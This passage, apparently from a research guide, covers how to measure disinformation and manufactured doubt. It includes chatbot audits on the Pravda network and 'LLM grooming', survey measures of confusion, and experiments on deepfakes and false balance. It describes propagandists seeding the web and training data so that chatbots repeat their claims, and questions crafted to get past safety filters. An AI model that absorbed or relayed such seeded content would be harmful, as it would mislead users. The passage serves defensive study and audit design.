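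Even a correct flag shows only that AI produced the wording, not whether the claims are true. A farmer who writes poor English may ask ChatGPT to rewrite his real complaint, and a press officer can write a false one by hand. The Hanover report on the cabal myth is probably AI-written, yet it rejects a falsehood. AI authorship mainly helps investigators explain how a small organisation could publish so much, as when Hanover posted 73 reports in two days.

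### Data voids and the Pravda network

A source with a small share of the web can still supply almost everything written about one question. A question on which little reliable text exists is called a data void. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike in Ukraine. Denmark's military denied that he existed. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that several chatbots repeated the story because almost nobody else had written about a Jepp Hansen.

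Breaking news also creates voids. On 20 October 2026, a fake video falsely accused a candidate for the US Senate in Texas of misconduct. The next morning, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview were repeating the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Journalists had not yet had time to publish a rebuttal for the chatbots to find.

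The main dispute about data voids concerns Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and other sources in dozens of languages. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) claimed that the network floods the web mainly to influence chatbots, a tactic others call LLM grooming. Both work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation and sells AI developers a product for blocking it.

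The size of the flood is uncertain. Sadeghi and Blachez say the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, estimated about 6,000 a day that year, rising to as many as 23,000 by May 2025, according to Pulse-Z.

NewsGuard's staff asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that Pravda had spread. They asked about each claim in three ways: innocently, with a leading question, and as someone who wanted to spread it. According to the AI Incident Database, 34 percent of the 450 answers repeated the claim, 48 percent debunked it and 18 percent did neither.

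In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating each question eight times per chatbot, from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site.

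| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Three on well-known claims, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Five taken from NewsGuard's test | 160 | 14 |
| Five on details found only in Pravda's stories | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because they can find little else on obscure questions. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations should have appeared for every type of question. They add that Pravda republishes almost everything, whereas a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects.

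The table supports the first of these conclusions, but the zero is based on only three well-known claims. The chatbots also differed widely, which the low average doesn't show. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda and Grok cited it six times, which leaves 28 citations for Copilot, or 35 percent of its answers to the ten more obscure questions.

Other audits also found few Pravda links. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD study, put questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18 percent of the 300 answers, but only two links led to Pravda. The share of answers with state-attributed sources rose from 11 percent for neutral questions to 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for those that demanded support for a fixed opinion.

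Obscure claims can also come from a much smaller publisher. In a 2026 study, the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. The models endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6 percent of answers, and rejected or debunked them in 52 percent (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). OpenAI replied that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral said that its raw model lacks features of its finished product.

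The two sides of the Pravda dispute are closer than they seem. Sadeghi herself uses data voids to explain why chatbots fail on obscure subjects and do well on famous ones, such as the massacre in Bucha. The two sides still disagree about whether the network fills these gaps on purpose. The main evidence that it does is a remark by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark shows that Dougan had the idea, but not that Pravda's operators were acting on it.

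A count of citations also cannot establish whether Pravda has influenced models through their training data, since a citation normally shows only what a chatbot found when it searched. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Pravda articles are in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, and that there are signs that models have absorbed them. Some developers now filter them out, including the team behind *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). But filtering one network may not be enough. When NewsGuard repeated its test in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same stories from other propaganda sites.

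### How to audit a chatbot

These disputes suggest that an investigator measuring the retrieval share of the factory owner's websites should start by writing perhaps 50 neutral questions about the fish, such as "What killed the fish in the river?" She should write them before reading his articles, because if she borrows his headlines, her searches will return his websites more often than an ordinary user's would. She can also ask leading versions, but should report those results separately, as Maristany de las Casas did.

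She also needs 50 questions on a control topic about which the owner has published nothing, perhaps a similar accident on another river. She needs the control because a company may change its chatbot during the study so that it cites more sources of every kind.

She then puts each question to each chatbot several times, in new conversations and from new accounts. Repeats are necessary because answers vary. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini's answers to the same question disagreed about 17 percent of the time on whether they supported the false claim. But repeats are no substitute for more questions. If she asks each question *m* times and the answers to one question have a correlation of ρ, then *n* answers are worth only about

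*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Alyukov and colleagues had 104 answers from each chatbot, eight to each of 13 questions. With a correlation of 0.5, those would be worth about 23.

For every answer, she saves the full text, the links, the date, the country and the chatbot's version, and notes whether it searched the web. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, according to their methodological appendix. She also has to open the links, because the cited pages may not support the answer. When Google's AI Overview repeated the accusation against the Texas candidate, it cited pages that did not mention it.

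Next, coders sort the answers by what each tells the user, without knowing the answers' dates. Alyukov and colleagues recorded only whether an answer supported a false claim, but about ten of the answers that cited Pravda presented its sites as part of a range of "conflicting reports". Such an answer would help a company that wants residents to think nobody knows what killed the fish. To measure a confusion campaign, coders therefore need categories beyond "true" and "false", including one for answers that present a settled question as disputed and another for "I don't know" answers.

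Finally, she repeats the procedure on fixed dates, ideally starting before the campaign. Suppose the share of answers citing the owner's sites rises from 2 to 14 percent on the fish questions, while the share citing similar little-known sites rises from 3 to 5 percent on the control questions. The estimated effect is (14 − 2) − (5 − 3), or 10 percentage points.

Investigators usually hear of a campaign too late to collect figures from before it began. With a site like Hanover, they could instead compare questions it has already covered with questions it covers later. To do this, they need to know when each page appeared, and the date printed on it may be unreliable. The Hanover report on racial bias is dated 25 June, although Responsible Statecraft says the institute began publishing on 6 August. The first copy in a web archive at least proves that a page existed by then.

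A chatbot may also cite a page that made no difference to its answer. If the chatbot's search tool lets the investigator block websites, she can ask the same questions with the owner's sites blocked and see whether the answers change. Contractors already run similar experiments for the opposite purpose. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that strategists for an Israeli-funded campaign separate from Hanover built nine websites and a simulated AI platform, then tested whether the platform used their pages.

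### The time that other people lose

A flood of documents can do harm even if no chatbot cites it, because somebody may have to read it. At 240 words a minute, Hanover's first nine days of reports would take 39 hours to read, and checking them is slower. A reader needs several minutes and a calculator to sort out one sentence in the report on racial bias. According to that sentence, attempts to draw biased content from six AI models succeeded "between 0% and 76%" of the time depending on the model, "averaging 75.7%". The range covers only antisemitic content, and the six figures behind it, which appear further down in the report, average 51 percent, whereas the 75.7 percent covers eight kinds of bias.

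American regulators have faced much larger floods. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign supporting repeal that submitted about 8.5 million of them, many in real people's names without their consent. A college student who opposed repeal had submitted another 7.7 million under invented names. Both efforts tried to persuade by imitating public support, but they also buried the comments of real people.

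Most of those comments were easy to group. The Pew Research Center found that only 6 percent of the 21.7 million were unique. Reading them all at a minute each would have taken about 360,000 hours, but reading one copy of each distinct comment would have taken far less. If a language model rewords every comment, reviewers can't save time this way. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of the 1,810 the government received. People who tried to tell his comments from human ones did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the government which comments were his and withdrew them.

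Researchers who search for all the studies on a question have a similar problem. In 2024, Jutta Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for phrases that ChatGPT often leaves in text, such as "as of my last knowledge update". They found 139 papers whose authors had apparently used it without saying so. Many concerned health, the environment or computing, and most were in journals outside the main academic indexes. The search could catch only careless authors, so 139 is a minimum. Unlike industry-funded research, a fabricated paper may have no real experiments behind it. According to Brandt, Meta found that the people promoting the Burke Institute had also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine research-hosting sites.

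Some campaigns seem to target reviewers' time. In Operation Overload, pro-Russian operators sent fake videos and images to journalists and fact-checkers and asked them to verify them. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that studies disinformation, reported in 2024 that the operators had contacted more than 800 organisations. A fact-checker who investigates such a video has less time for other work, and if she publishes a correction, more people hear of the claim. The hours spent on these requests would therefore be a better measure of this campaign than the number of people who believed the videos. Fact-checkers could record those hours and the requests they had to leave unanswered.

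## Choosing measures of confusion in an audience

Suppose a laboratory has traced the dead fish to the factory's solvent. An investigator asks 100 residents whether solvent killed the fish. Seventy say yes, 20 are unsure and 10 say no. A month later, after the owner has flooded the web with rival explanations, 50 say yes, 40 are unsure and 10 say no. If the investigator counts only false beliefs, she will find no change.

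She would also be misled if she left out the unsure residents, as researchers often do. The share of correct answers would then fall only from 88 to 83 percent. If her questionnaire instead made everyone choose yes or no, and the unsure residents split evenly, wrong answers would rise from 20 to 30. It would look as if the owner had persuaded ten people that his factory was innocent, when he had persuaded nobody.

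### Counting people who don't know

Many questionnaires force people to guess. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, cites an analysis of 180 surveys. More than 90 percent of the surveys offered no way to say "I don't know" and used wording that encouraged guessing. This raised the share of wrong answers from 16 to 25 percent. Only 5 percent of all answers were wrong and came from people who said they were confident.

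The political scientist Adam Berinsky argues that "don't know" answers are data. In *Former RSF Visiting Scholar Adam Berinsky Discusses His Book*, a Russell Sage Foundation interview, he says that 20 to 35 percent of people typically answer "don't know" when he asks about political rumours, such as whether George W. Bush was involved in the 9/11 attacks. When he asked some of them what they had heard, they said, in effect, that there must be some truth behind the rumours. Berinsky wants to maximise the number of people who reject a false rumour, which is harder than minimising the number who accept it. He considers it very bad for democracy if many voters are unsure whether an election was stolen, even if few of them say it was.

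Counting people who are unsure about a rumour, as well as those who believe it, can change the apparent size of a problem. According to EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*, polls in 2009 and 2010 found that about 30 percent of Americans believed Barack Obama's health care law would create "death panels" to decide who deserved treatment. Another 20 percent or so were unsure, so about half the public had not rejected the rumour.

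But people say "I don't know" for different reasons. Albertson, in *A Discussion of Adam Berinsky's Political Rumors*, notes that they may be disengaged, generally sceptical or truly unsure. They may also be hiding an opinion. Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, examined a 1992 survey that asked Americans whether the federal government should ensure that black and white children went to the same schools. Thirty-five percent gave no opinion, and his statistical model indicated that some of them opposed integration but didn't want to say so. In a town where people look down on anyone who doubts vaccines, a rise in don't-know answers could likewise come from people whom a campaign has persuaded to doubt vaccines but who don't want to admit it.

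The investigator can therefore ask the unsure residents why they are unsure. Some may not have followed the story, and others may prefer not to say. If residents say they have heard too many conflicting explanations, or that nobody can ever know, the owner's campaign is a more likely cause. She also has to word her questions the same way each time. The 1992 survey first asked people whether they had an opinion, which made it easy to give none.

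For campaigns that ended long ago, old polls may be the only evidence available. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) analysed 161 survey questions and found that the percentage of don't-know answers to a question explained about half the variation in the average confidence of the other respondents. So if don't-know answers rose during a campaign, the people who still gave an opinion probably became less sure of it too.

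### How sure people are

A resident can keep the right answer and become less sure of it. To detect this, the investigator can ask how likely it is, from 0 to 100 percent, that solvent killed the fish. She can then calculate the entropy of each resident's answer *p*,

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 bits if the resident is certain either way and 1 bit if she says 50 percent. This is the formula that scored how evenly a publisher divides its articles, applied to one person's belief in a claim that is either true or false. At 90 percent the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 60 percent it is 0.97. A resident who drops from 90 to 60 percent would still answer yes to a yes-or-no question, but her uncertainty has doubled.

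Averaging the residents' entropies gives a different result from averaging their probabilities and then calculating the entropy. Suppose that half the residents say 90 percent and half say 30 percent. Their individual entropies are 0.469 and 0.881 bits, which average 0.675. If the investigator averages the probabilities first, she gets 60 percent, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The difference, 0.296 bits, measures how much the residents disagree with each other. If all of them had said 60 percent, both calculations would have given 0.971 bits and the difference would have been zero.

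This split shows what changed in the earlier example of a survey about air pollution and lung cancer, in which eighty people answered 0 and twenty answered 100 before a campaign, and all hundred answered 20 afterwards. The entropy of the group's average is 0.72 bits both times, but its source changed entirely from disagreement between people who were certain to individual uncertainty.

Entropy doesn't measure which side a resident believes. A resident whose probability falls from 90 to 10 percent has come over to the owner's side, but her entropy is the same as before. The investigator should therefore also report the average probability.

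A researcher also has to decide how to treat answers of 50 percent, because many people who give them mean that they have no idea. *What can we learn from the fifties?* examined forecasts of share returns and estimated that at least 65 percent of the 50s conveyed no information. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, asked 5,366 Dutch people about risks such as catching the flu. Those who clicked on a line running from 0 to 100 gave fewer 50s than those who typed a number, and their answers predicted health behaviour and outcomes at least as well.

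This is a reason to use the line in most surveys, but in a study of confusion it could hide the effect. Bruine de Bruin and Carman describe earlier research suggesting that people who would type 50 to mean "no idea" may click anywhere on the line. Someone who has no idea but happens to click on 85 would count as fairly sure. A don't-know button beside the line should help with both problems.

People who claim to be certain are often less certain when asked again. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, surveyed the same people twice. Those who first said they were 100 percent certain of a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 95 percent the second time, compared with about 75 percent for those who had been certain of a wrong answer. If the investigator requestioned residents who were certain before the campaign, she would probably find more doubt even if none of them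 had read the owner's articles. So she also needs a comparison group that answers twice without seeing the articles.

Part of this instability comes from how people use the scale. Graham had respondents guess how certain four imaginary people were, then told them which level of certainty fitted each case. The exercise took 60 to 90 seconds and increased the stability of measured misperceptions by about 40 percent.

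### Experts, trust and giving up

Some people keep their own opinion but come to think the experts are divided, which is the impression the cigarette companies tried to create. The investigator can ask, "Of every 100 toxicologists who have studied these fish, how many think solvent killed them?" and compare the answers with a survey of toxicologists. Here too, an answer of 50 may be a guess. A resident who correctly answers 95 may also think all 95 are corrupt, which a question about agreement won't reveal.

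Questions about trust can reveal confusion. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as strategy*, describe a shift from persuasion to "epistemic disruption", in which misinformation makes people distrustful as well as uncertain. A question about trust in "the media" is too vague to measure this, since it covers both the local newspaper and the owner's websites. Naming several sources, some reliable and some not, works better. If trust in the laboratory falls while trust in the owner's websites stays the same, the residents have become worse at choosing whom to believe. If trust in every source falls, they have become more distrustful in general. A fall in trust can also be justified, for instance if the laboratory turns out to have mislabelled its samples.

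It is easier to observe whether people give up looking for information than to ask them, because people remember poorly what they have read. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* describes an American survey in which 15 percent of people said they remembered fake news stories from the 2016 election campaign, but 14 percent said they remembered stories the researchers had made up. Instead of asking, the investigator could offer residents the laboratory's report and record whether they open it, or give them ten minutes online to find out what killed the fish and note when they stop.

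However, people also stop early when they have found the answer. She should count only those who stop while they are still unsure, and ask them whether they think the answer can be found at all. Residents who are certain of something false may not search either, but they have been persuaded rather than confused.

### Telling true claims from false ones

A campaign may also affect how people judge claims that it never mentioned. The usual test presents a mixture of true and false claims and asks people which ones they accept. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, analyse the answers with signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how well people distinguish signals from noise. If a person accepts a share *H* of the true claims and a share *F* of the false ones, her discernment *d′* and response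 bias *c* are

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2,

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 20 percent becomes −0.84. Discernment is how well she tells true claims from false ones, and it is zero if she accepts both equally often. Response bias is her readiness to accept or reject claims of either kind. It is positive if she tends to reject them and negative if she tends to accept them.

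| Residents | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| After, if they distrust everything | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| After, if they are confused | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

In the second row, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.08) is −1.41, so *d′* is 0.25 + 1.41 = 1.66 and *c* is −(0.25 − 1.41)/2 = 0.58. The distrustful residents can tell true from false about as well as before, but they now need more convincing before they accept anything. The confused residents have lost most of that ability.

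Both groups accept 60 percent of the true claims, so a test with only true claims could not distinguish them. A test with only false claims would make distrust look like an improvement, because acceptance of false claims falls from 20 to 8 percent. Efforts to fight misinformation can increase distrust as a side effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports this result from experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

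Subtracting the two percentages is also misleading. The gap between true and false claims shrinks from 60 points to 52 among the distrustful residents, as if they had become less discerning. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, demonstrate a similar problem with ratings. They modelled people with identical discernment who rated news from 1 to 7. On average, true news scored 1.00 point higher than false news when these people used the whole scale, but 2.18 points higher when they gave mostly 1s and 7s.

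Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim is rated higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It uses only the order of the ratings, and in their model it varied by less than 0.02 between the ways of using the scale. It also lets the investigator offer answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", so unsure people don't have to guess. If impressions of true and false claims both follow normal curves of equal width, the area is about 0.88 for the residents before the campaign and 0.64 for the confused residents.

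An investigator should compare the response bias of residents who saw the campaign with that of residents who didn't, instead of comparing either with zero, because people can have a positive bias without a campaign. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined data from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People generally rated true news as more accurate than false news, but they were somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. They were especially sceptical of news that didn't suit their politics. Pfänder and Altay used differences in average ratings, the measure that Higham and colleagues criticise, because they lacked individual ratings for many of the studies. For the studies with individual ratings, *d′* and *c* supported the same main conclusions.

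She should also calculate response bias separately for different kinds of claim. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026) did this for pro-Russian and anti-Russian statements, because mixing the two can hide a bias towards one side. Repetition could cause a similar problem. *Educated but easily fooled?* (Max Planck Society) summarises a review of 31 American studies, which found that people were more likely to call news true if it was familiar. The owner's flood might therefore make residents more willing to accept the claims it repeats and less willing to accept everything else, and an overall average could show no change.

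The test can also fail if it uses the wrong claims. Much manufactured doubt consists of true statements, such as "Fish sometimes die in hot weather." A resident who accepts this statement raises her discernment score because she is right. The investigator needs to test whether residents accept the conclusion the owner wants them to draw from it, such as "The cause of the fish deaths is still unknown."

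A resident who accepts every true claim or no false ones would have an infinite *d′*. Batailler and colleagues mention a standard correction that replaces a share of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*) and a share of 0 with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of claims of that kind (true or false). With ten true claims, 100 percent becomes 95 percent.

### When doubt is the right answer

More uncertainty is sometimes an improvement. On the day the fish died, nobody knew why, so a resident who was 95 percent sure that hot weather had killed them was far too sure. If a newspaper article brought her down to 40 percent, it helped her. But the entropy of her belief would have risen from 0.29 to 0.97 bits, and anyone who measured only entropy would have counted the article as harmful.

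If the investigator knows the right answer, she can use a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected score when they state what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score,

(*p* − *x*)²,

where *p* is the probability a person gives to a claim and *x* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The resident's score for the hot weather explanation, which turned out to be wrong, improved from 0.90 to 0.16. For comparison, take the smoker who went from 95 to 70 percent sure that smoking causes lung cancer after reading that several professors disputed it. Her entropy rose too, from 0.29 to 0.88 bits, but her score got worse, from 0.0025 to 0.09.

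A single score can be unfair, because sensible people are sometimes unlucky. If the evidence made an explanation 80 percent likely and it turned out to be false, someone who said 80 percent would score worse than someone who had guessed 20. The investigator can reduce the role of luck by averaging over many claims. She can also set a benchmark *q*, the probability that the evidence supported at the time. If *q* is right, a person who says *p* can expect a Brier score of

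(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term is the unavoidable penalty for uncertainty in the evidence itself. The first is the extra penalty for believing more or less than the evidence supports. It is zero when *p* equals *q*, so nobody can improve her expected score by giving any other number, which makes the rule proper. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 60 percent likely. Someone who moves from 95 to 65 percent reduces her extra penalty from 0.12 to almost nothing, so her new doubt is warranted. If she then falls to 30 percent, the extra penalty rises to 0.09, so her further doubt is unwarranted.

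The investigator should set the benchmark before she sees anyone's answers and base it only on evidence that existed at the time. Supran and Oreskes had a similar problem when they chose the last year in which they would treat ExxonMobil's doubts about climate change as reasonable.

She also has to decide whose evidence to base the benchmark on. A resident who has read thirty of the owner's articles and never heard of the laboratory's test may be responding sensibly to what she knows, but her doubt is still a harm the campaign caused. To measure that harm, the benchmark should come from the full public evidence, including the laboratory's result. If it came only from what residents had seen, a campaign that misled them thoroughly enough would seem to have done no harm.

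Experts sometimes disagree. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how researchers asked public health and technology experts in 2005, before a meeting about avian flu, how likely the H5N1 virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. An investigator can use answers like these as a range instead of a single benchmark. If most experts put the probability of a claim between 40 and 70 percent, she has no grounds to object when a member of the public lowers their estimate from 60 to 45 percent, but she does if it falls from 60 to 15.

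If the experts' answers run from 10 to 90 percent, almost any answer from the audience will fall within that range, and she will learn little from the method. She can still ask people about narrower points that nobody seriously disputes, such as whether the laboratory found solvent in the fish. She can also ask them how divided the experts are and compare their answers with the actual division.

The choice of experts matters because a campaign can recruit its own, as John Hill's staff did for the cigarette companies. The investigator could select people who had published research on the question before the campaign began, collect their answers privately, and report the range of answers with and without the experts funded by an interested company. She shouldn't leave anyone out merely for disagreeing with the rest, or the benchmark will only reflect the view she started with.

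### Matching the measure to the harm

| Suspected harm | Measure |
|---|---|
| People abandon a correct belief without adopting a false one | Share of don't-know answers, with a question about the reason |
| People become less sure than the evidence justifies | Stated probabilities, scored against the truth or a benchmark |
| People split into opposing camps | Entropy of the group's average minus average individual entropy |
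| People can't tell true claims from false ones | *d′* or the area under the ROC curve |
| People reject claims whether or not they are true | *c* |
| People wrongly think that experts are divided | Perceived expert agreement, compared with a survey of experts |
| People stop trusting reliable sources | Trust in named sources, both reliable and unreliable |
| People give up looking for the answer | Share who stop searching while still unsure |

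## What experiments and exposed campaigns show about effects on people

Most experiments on false content measure only whether people believe it. In 2020 the political communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published the first experiment on deepfakes, videos in which software makes someone appear to say things they never said. They also counted how many people were left unsure. They used a video that BuzzFeed had made as a warning, in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump and then a split screen reveals that the actor Jordan Peele is supplying the voice.

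Vaccari and Chadwick randomly assigned 2,005 British people to watch a 4-second clip in which Obama appears to insult Trump, a 26-second clip that ended with the insult, or the full video. They then asked them whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

| Version | Yes | Don't know | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video, revealing the fake | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

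People who saw a deceptive clip, with the reveal cut out, were 8 to 9 percentage points more likely to answer "don't know" than people who saw the reveal. Counting only the yes answers would have suggested that cutting it did no harm.

The experiment had no comparison group that watched an unrelated video or no video. So the clips may have made people unsure, or the reveal may have made people surer than they would otherwise have been. Vaccari and Chadwick acknowledge that the question also inflated uncertainty in all three groups, because nobody can know what Obama has said in private.

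The researchers also asked people how much they trusted political news on social media, on a four-point scale. Watching a deceptive clip raised the probability of a "don't know" answer by 0.085, and people who gave that answer scored 0.175 points lower on trust, after adjusting for their earlier trust in such news. Multiplying the two numbers gives an indirect effect of −0.015 points, which is tiny. The second number is also only a correlation, because the researchers could randomly assign videos but not uncertainty. Someone in a suspicious mood might both answer "don't know" and report low trust. The clips had no significant effect on trust apart from this indirect path.

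The experiment is therefore good evidence that hiding a fake leaves more people unsure than revealing it does, but weak evidence about trust. It also tested only one video, watched once or twice, which is very different from exposure to a large volume of text.

People who come across a fake outside an experiment may judge it mainly by their politics. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a recording that a news presenter posted in March 2024 to accuse Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, of ordering an attack on civilians. Investigators later found that the recording was AI-generated. Only 10.3 percent of the comments mentioned AI. Most people who rejected the recording did so because it conflicted with their political views, and some who believed it explained it to suit themselves. But people who post comments usually have an opinion, so a study of comments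 will miss many who were left unsure.

### Two quotations and a table of experts

The cigarette companies wanted the public to think scientists were divided. Journalists can give the same impression by quoting one expert from each side of a question on which nearly all experts agree. Critics call this false balance. We might expect readers to correct for it if they knew how many experts were on each side.

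In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) gave every participant a table showing how many experts on a panel were for, against or undecided. The experts were real film critics judging films or economists judging policy questions, and on some topics nearly all of them agreed. Some participants also read one comment from each side, and Koehler told them exactly how he had chosen the comments.

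The comments didn't include the number of experts on each side, and the table had already given the full count. Even so, people who read the comments thought the experts agreed less. They also distinguished less clearly between topics with and without a consensus, and were less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, they were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

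Koehler suggests several explanations. People may not allow for the fact that someone picked the comments, two opposing voices may pull their estimates towards an even split, or any conflict may make them less confident. His experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these. The first explanation would support an assumption that seemed doubtful in the model by Weatherall and colleagues, that policy makers treat a propagandist's selection of studies as a random sample. Koehler's participants would have made a similar mistake even though he had told them about the selection.

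Earlier experiments, which Koehler reviewed, used newspaper articles and had less consistent results. In several by Graham Dixon, Christopher Clarke and their colleagues, people who read a "balanced" article about vaccines and autism thought experts were more divided and less certain than people who read an accurate one. In another experiment, mentioning studies with opposite results made science seem less certain, but quoting a dissenting expert had no reliable effect. In yet another, reading a pair of conflicting articles made people less certain about one issue and more certain about another.

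*The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* (Northwestern University, 2022) reports newer research in which false balance led people to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change. It also reports that people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement emphasising how widely experts agree. This is compatible with Koehler's result, since a statement can weaken the effect of false balance without removing it. Readers may also find a sentence saying that most experts agree easier to use than a table from which they must work this out themselves.

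Many people do not know what experts think. In a 2013 survey, 28 percent of Americans said they didn't know what share of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. This was the most common response, and only 22 percent put the share above 80 percent. Years of false balance and organised doubt or a lack of interest could have produced these answers, and a single survey can't show which did.

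### When politicians call a true report fake

A person can also create doubt about one inconvenient fact by calling it fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. It depends on the public knowing that convincing fakes exist, which makes the false accusation plausible.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, looked for this benefit in five experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants read or watched a real report of an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the report false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other accused the politician's opponents. Everyone else saw no reply.

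When the report was in writing, the reply about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations across the experiments, and the reply about opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw one. Supporters of the other party also became less opposed to the politician.

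When people watched the remark on video, the replies failed to raise support in three of four tests. The exception was in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when accusing opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the elections may have made people more partisan. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22 percent in the first experiment to 8 percent. The wording of the replies also differed between text and video. The politician merely denied the written story but claimed that the video was a deepfake, which is harder to believe because someone would have had to make it. Video generators have improved much since 2022, so this reassuring result needs to be tested again.

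The replies' effect on belief is less clear. Three experiments found no significant effect. In the last one, the researchers asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words in the report, and offered five answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

| Reply | Agreed | Middle answer | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| Hard to know what is true | 36% | 36% | 29% |
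| Blaming opponents | 35% | 38% | 28% |

With either reply, more than half of the fall in agreement is matched by a rise in middle answers, and the rest by a rise in disbelief. That may be enough for a politician trying to survive a scandal. The middle answer is an imperfect measure of uncertainty, though, because there was no separate "don't know" option and some people may have chosen the middle out of indifference.

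Schiff and colleagues expected the replies to damage trust in the media too, but found no significant effect. Only 23 to 33 percent of people who saw no reply said they trusted the media, so there was little trust to lose. Calling the report misinformation worked better than apologising, but the evidence shows only that it did at least as well as a plain denial. This casts some doubt on the theory, since the politicians' gains may owe little to public awareness of fakes. In a further test, a fact-check could eliminate those gains.

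### Warnings that lower trust

Warnings about false content can have a similar effect to the content itself. Emma Hoes and colleagues, in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. Each type came in its usual form and in one that the researchers hoped would do less harm. People then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. The table shows how much the Americans' average ratings differed from those of people who saw none of these posts.

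| Posts | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check focused on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check focused on the claim | −0.37 | Not significant |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | Not significant |
| Tips for spotting biased news | Not significant | −0.10 |
| Coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Coverage adding that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 |

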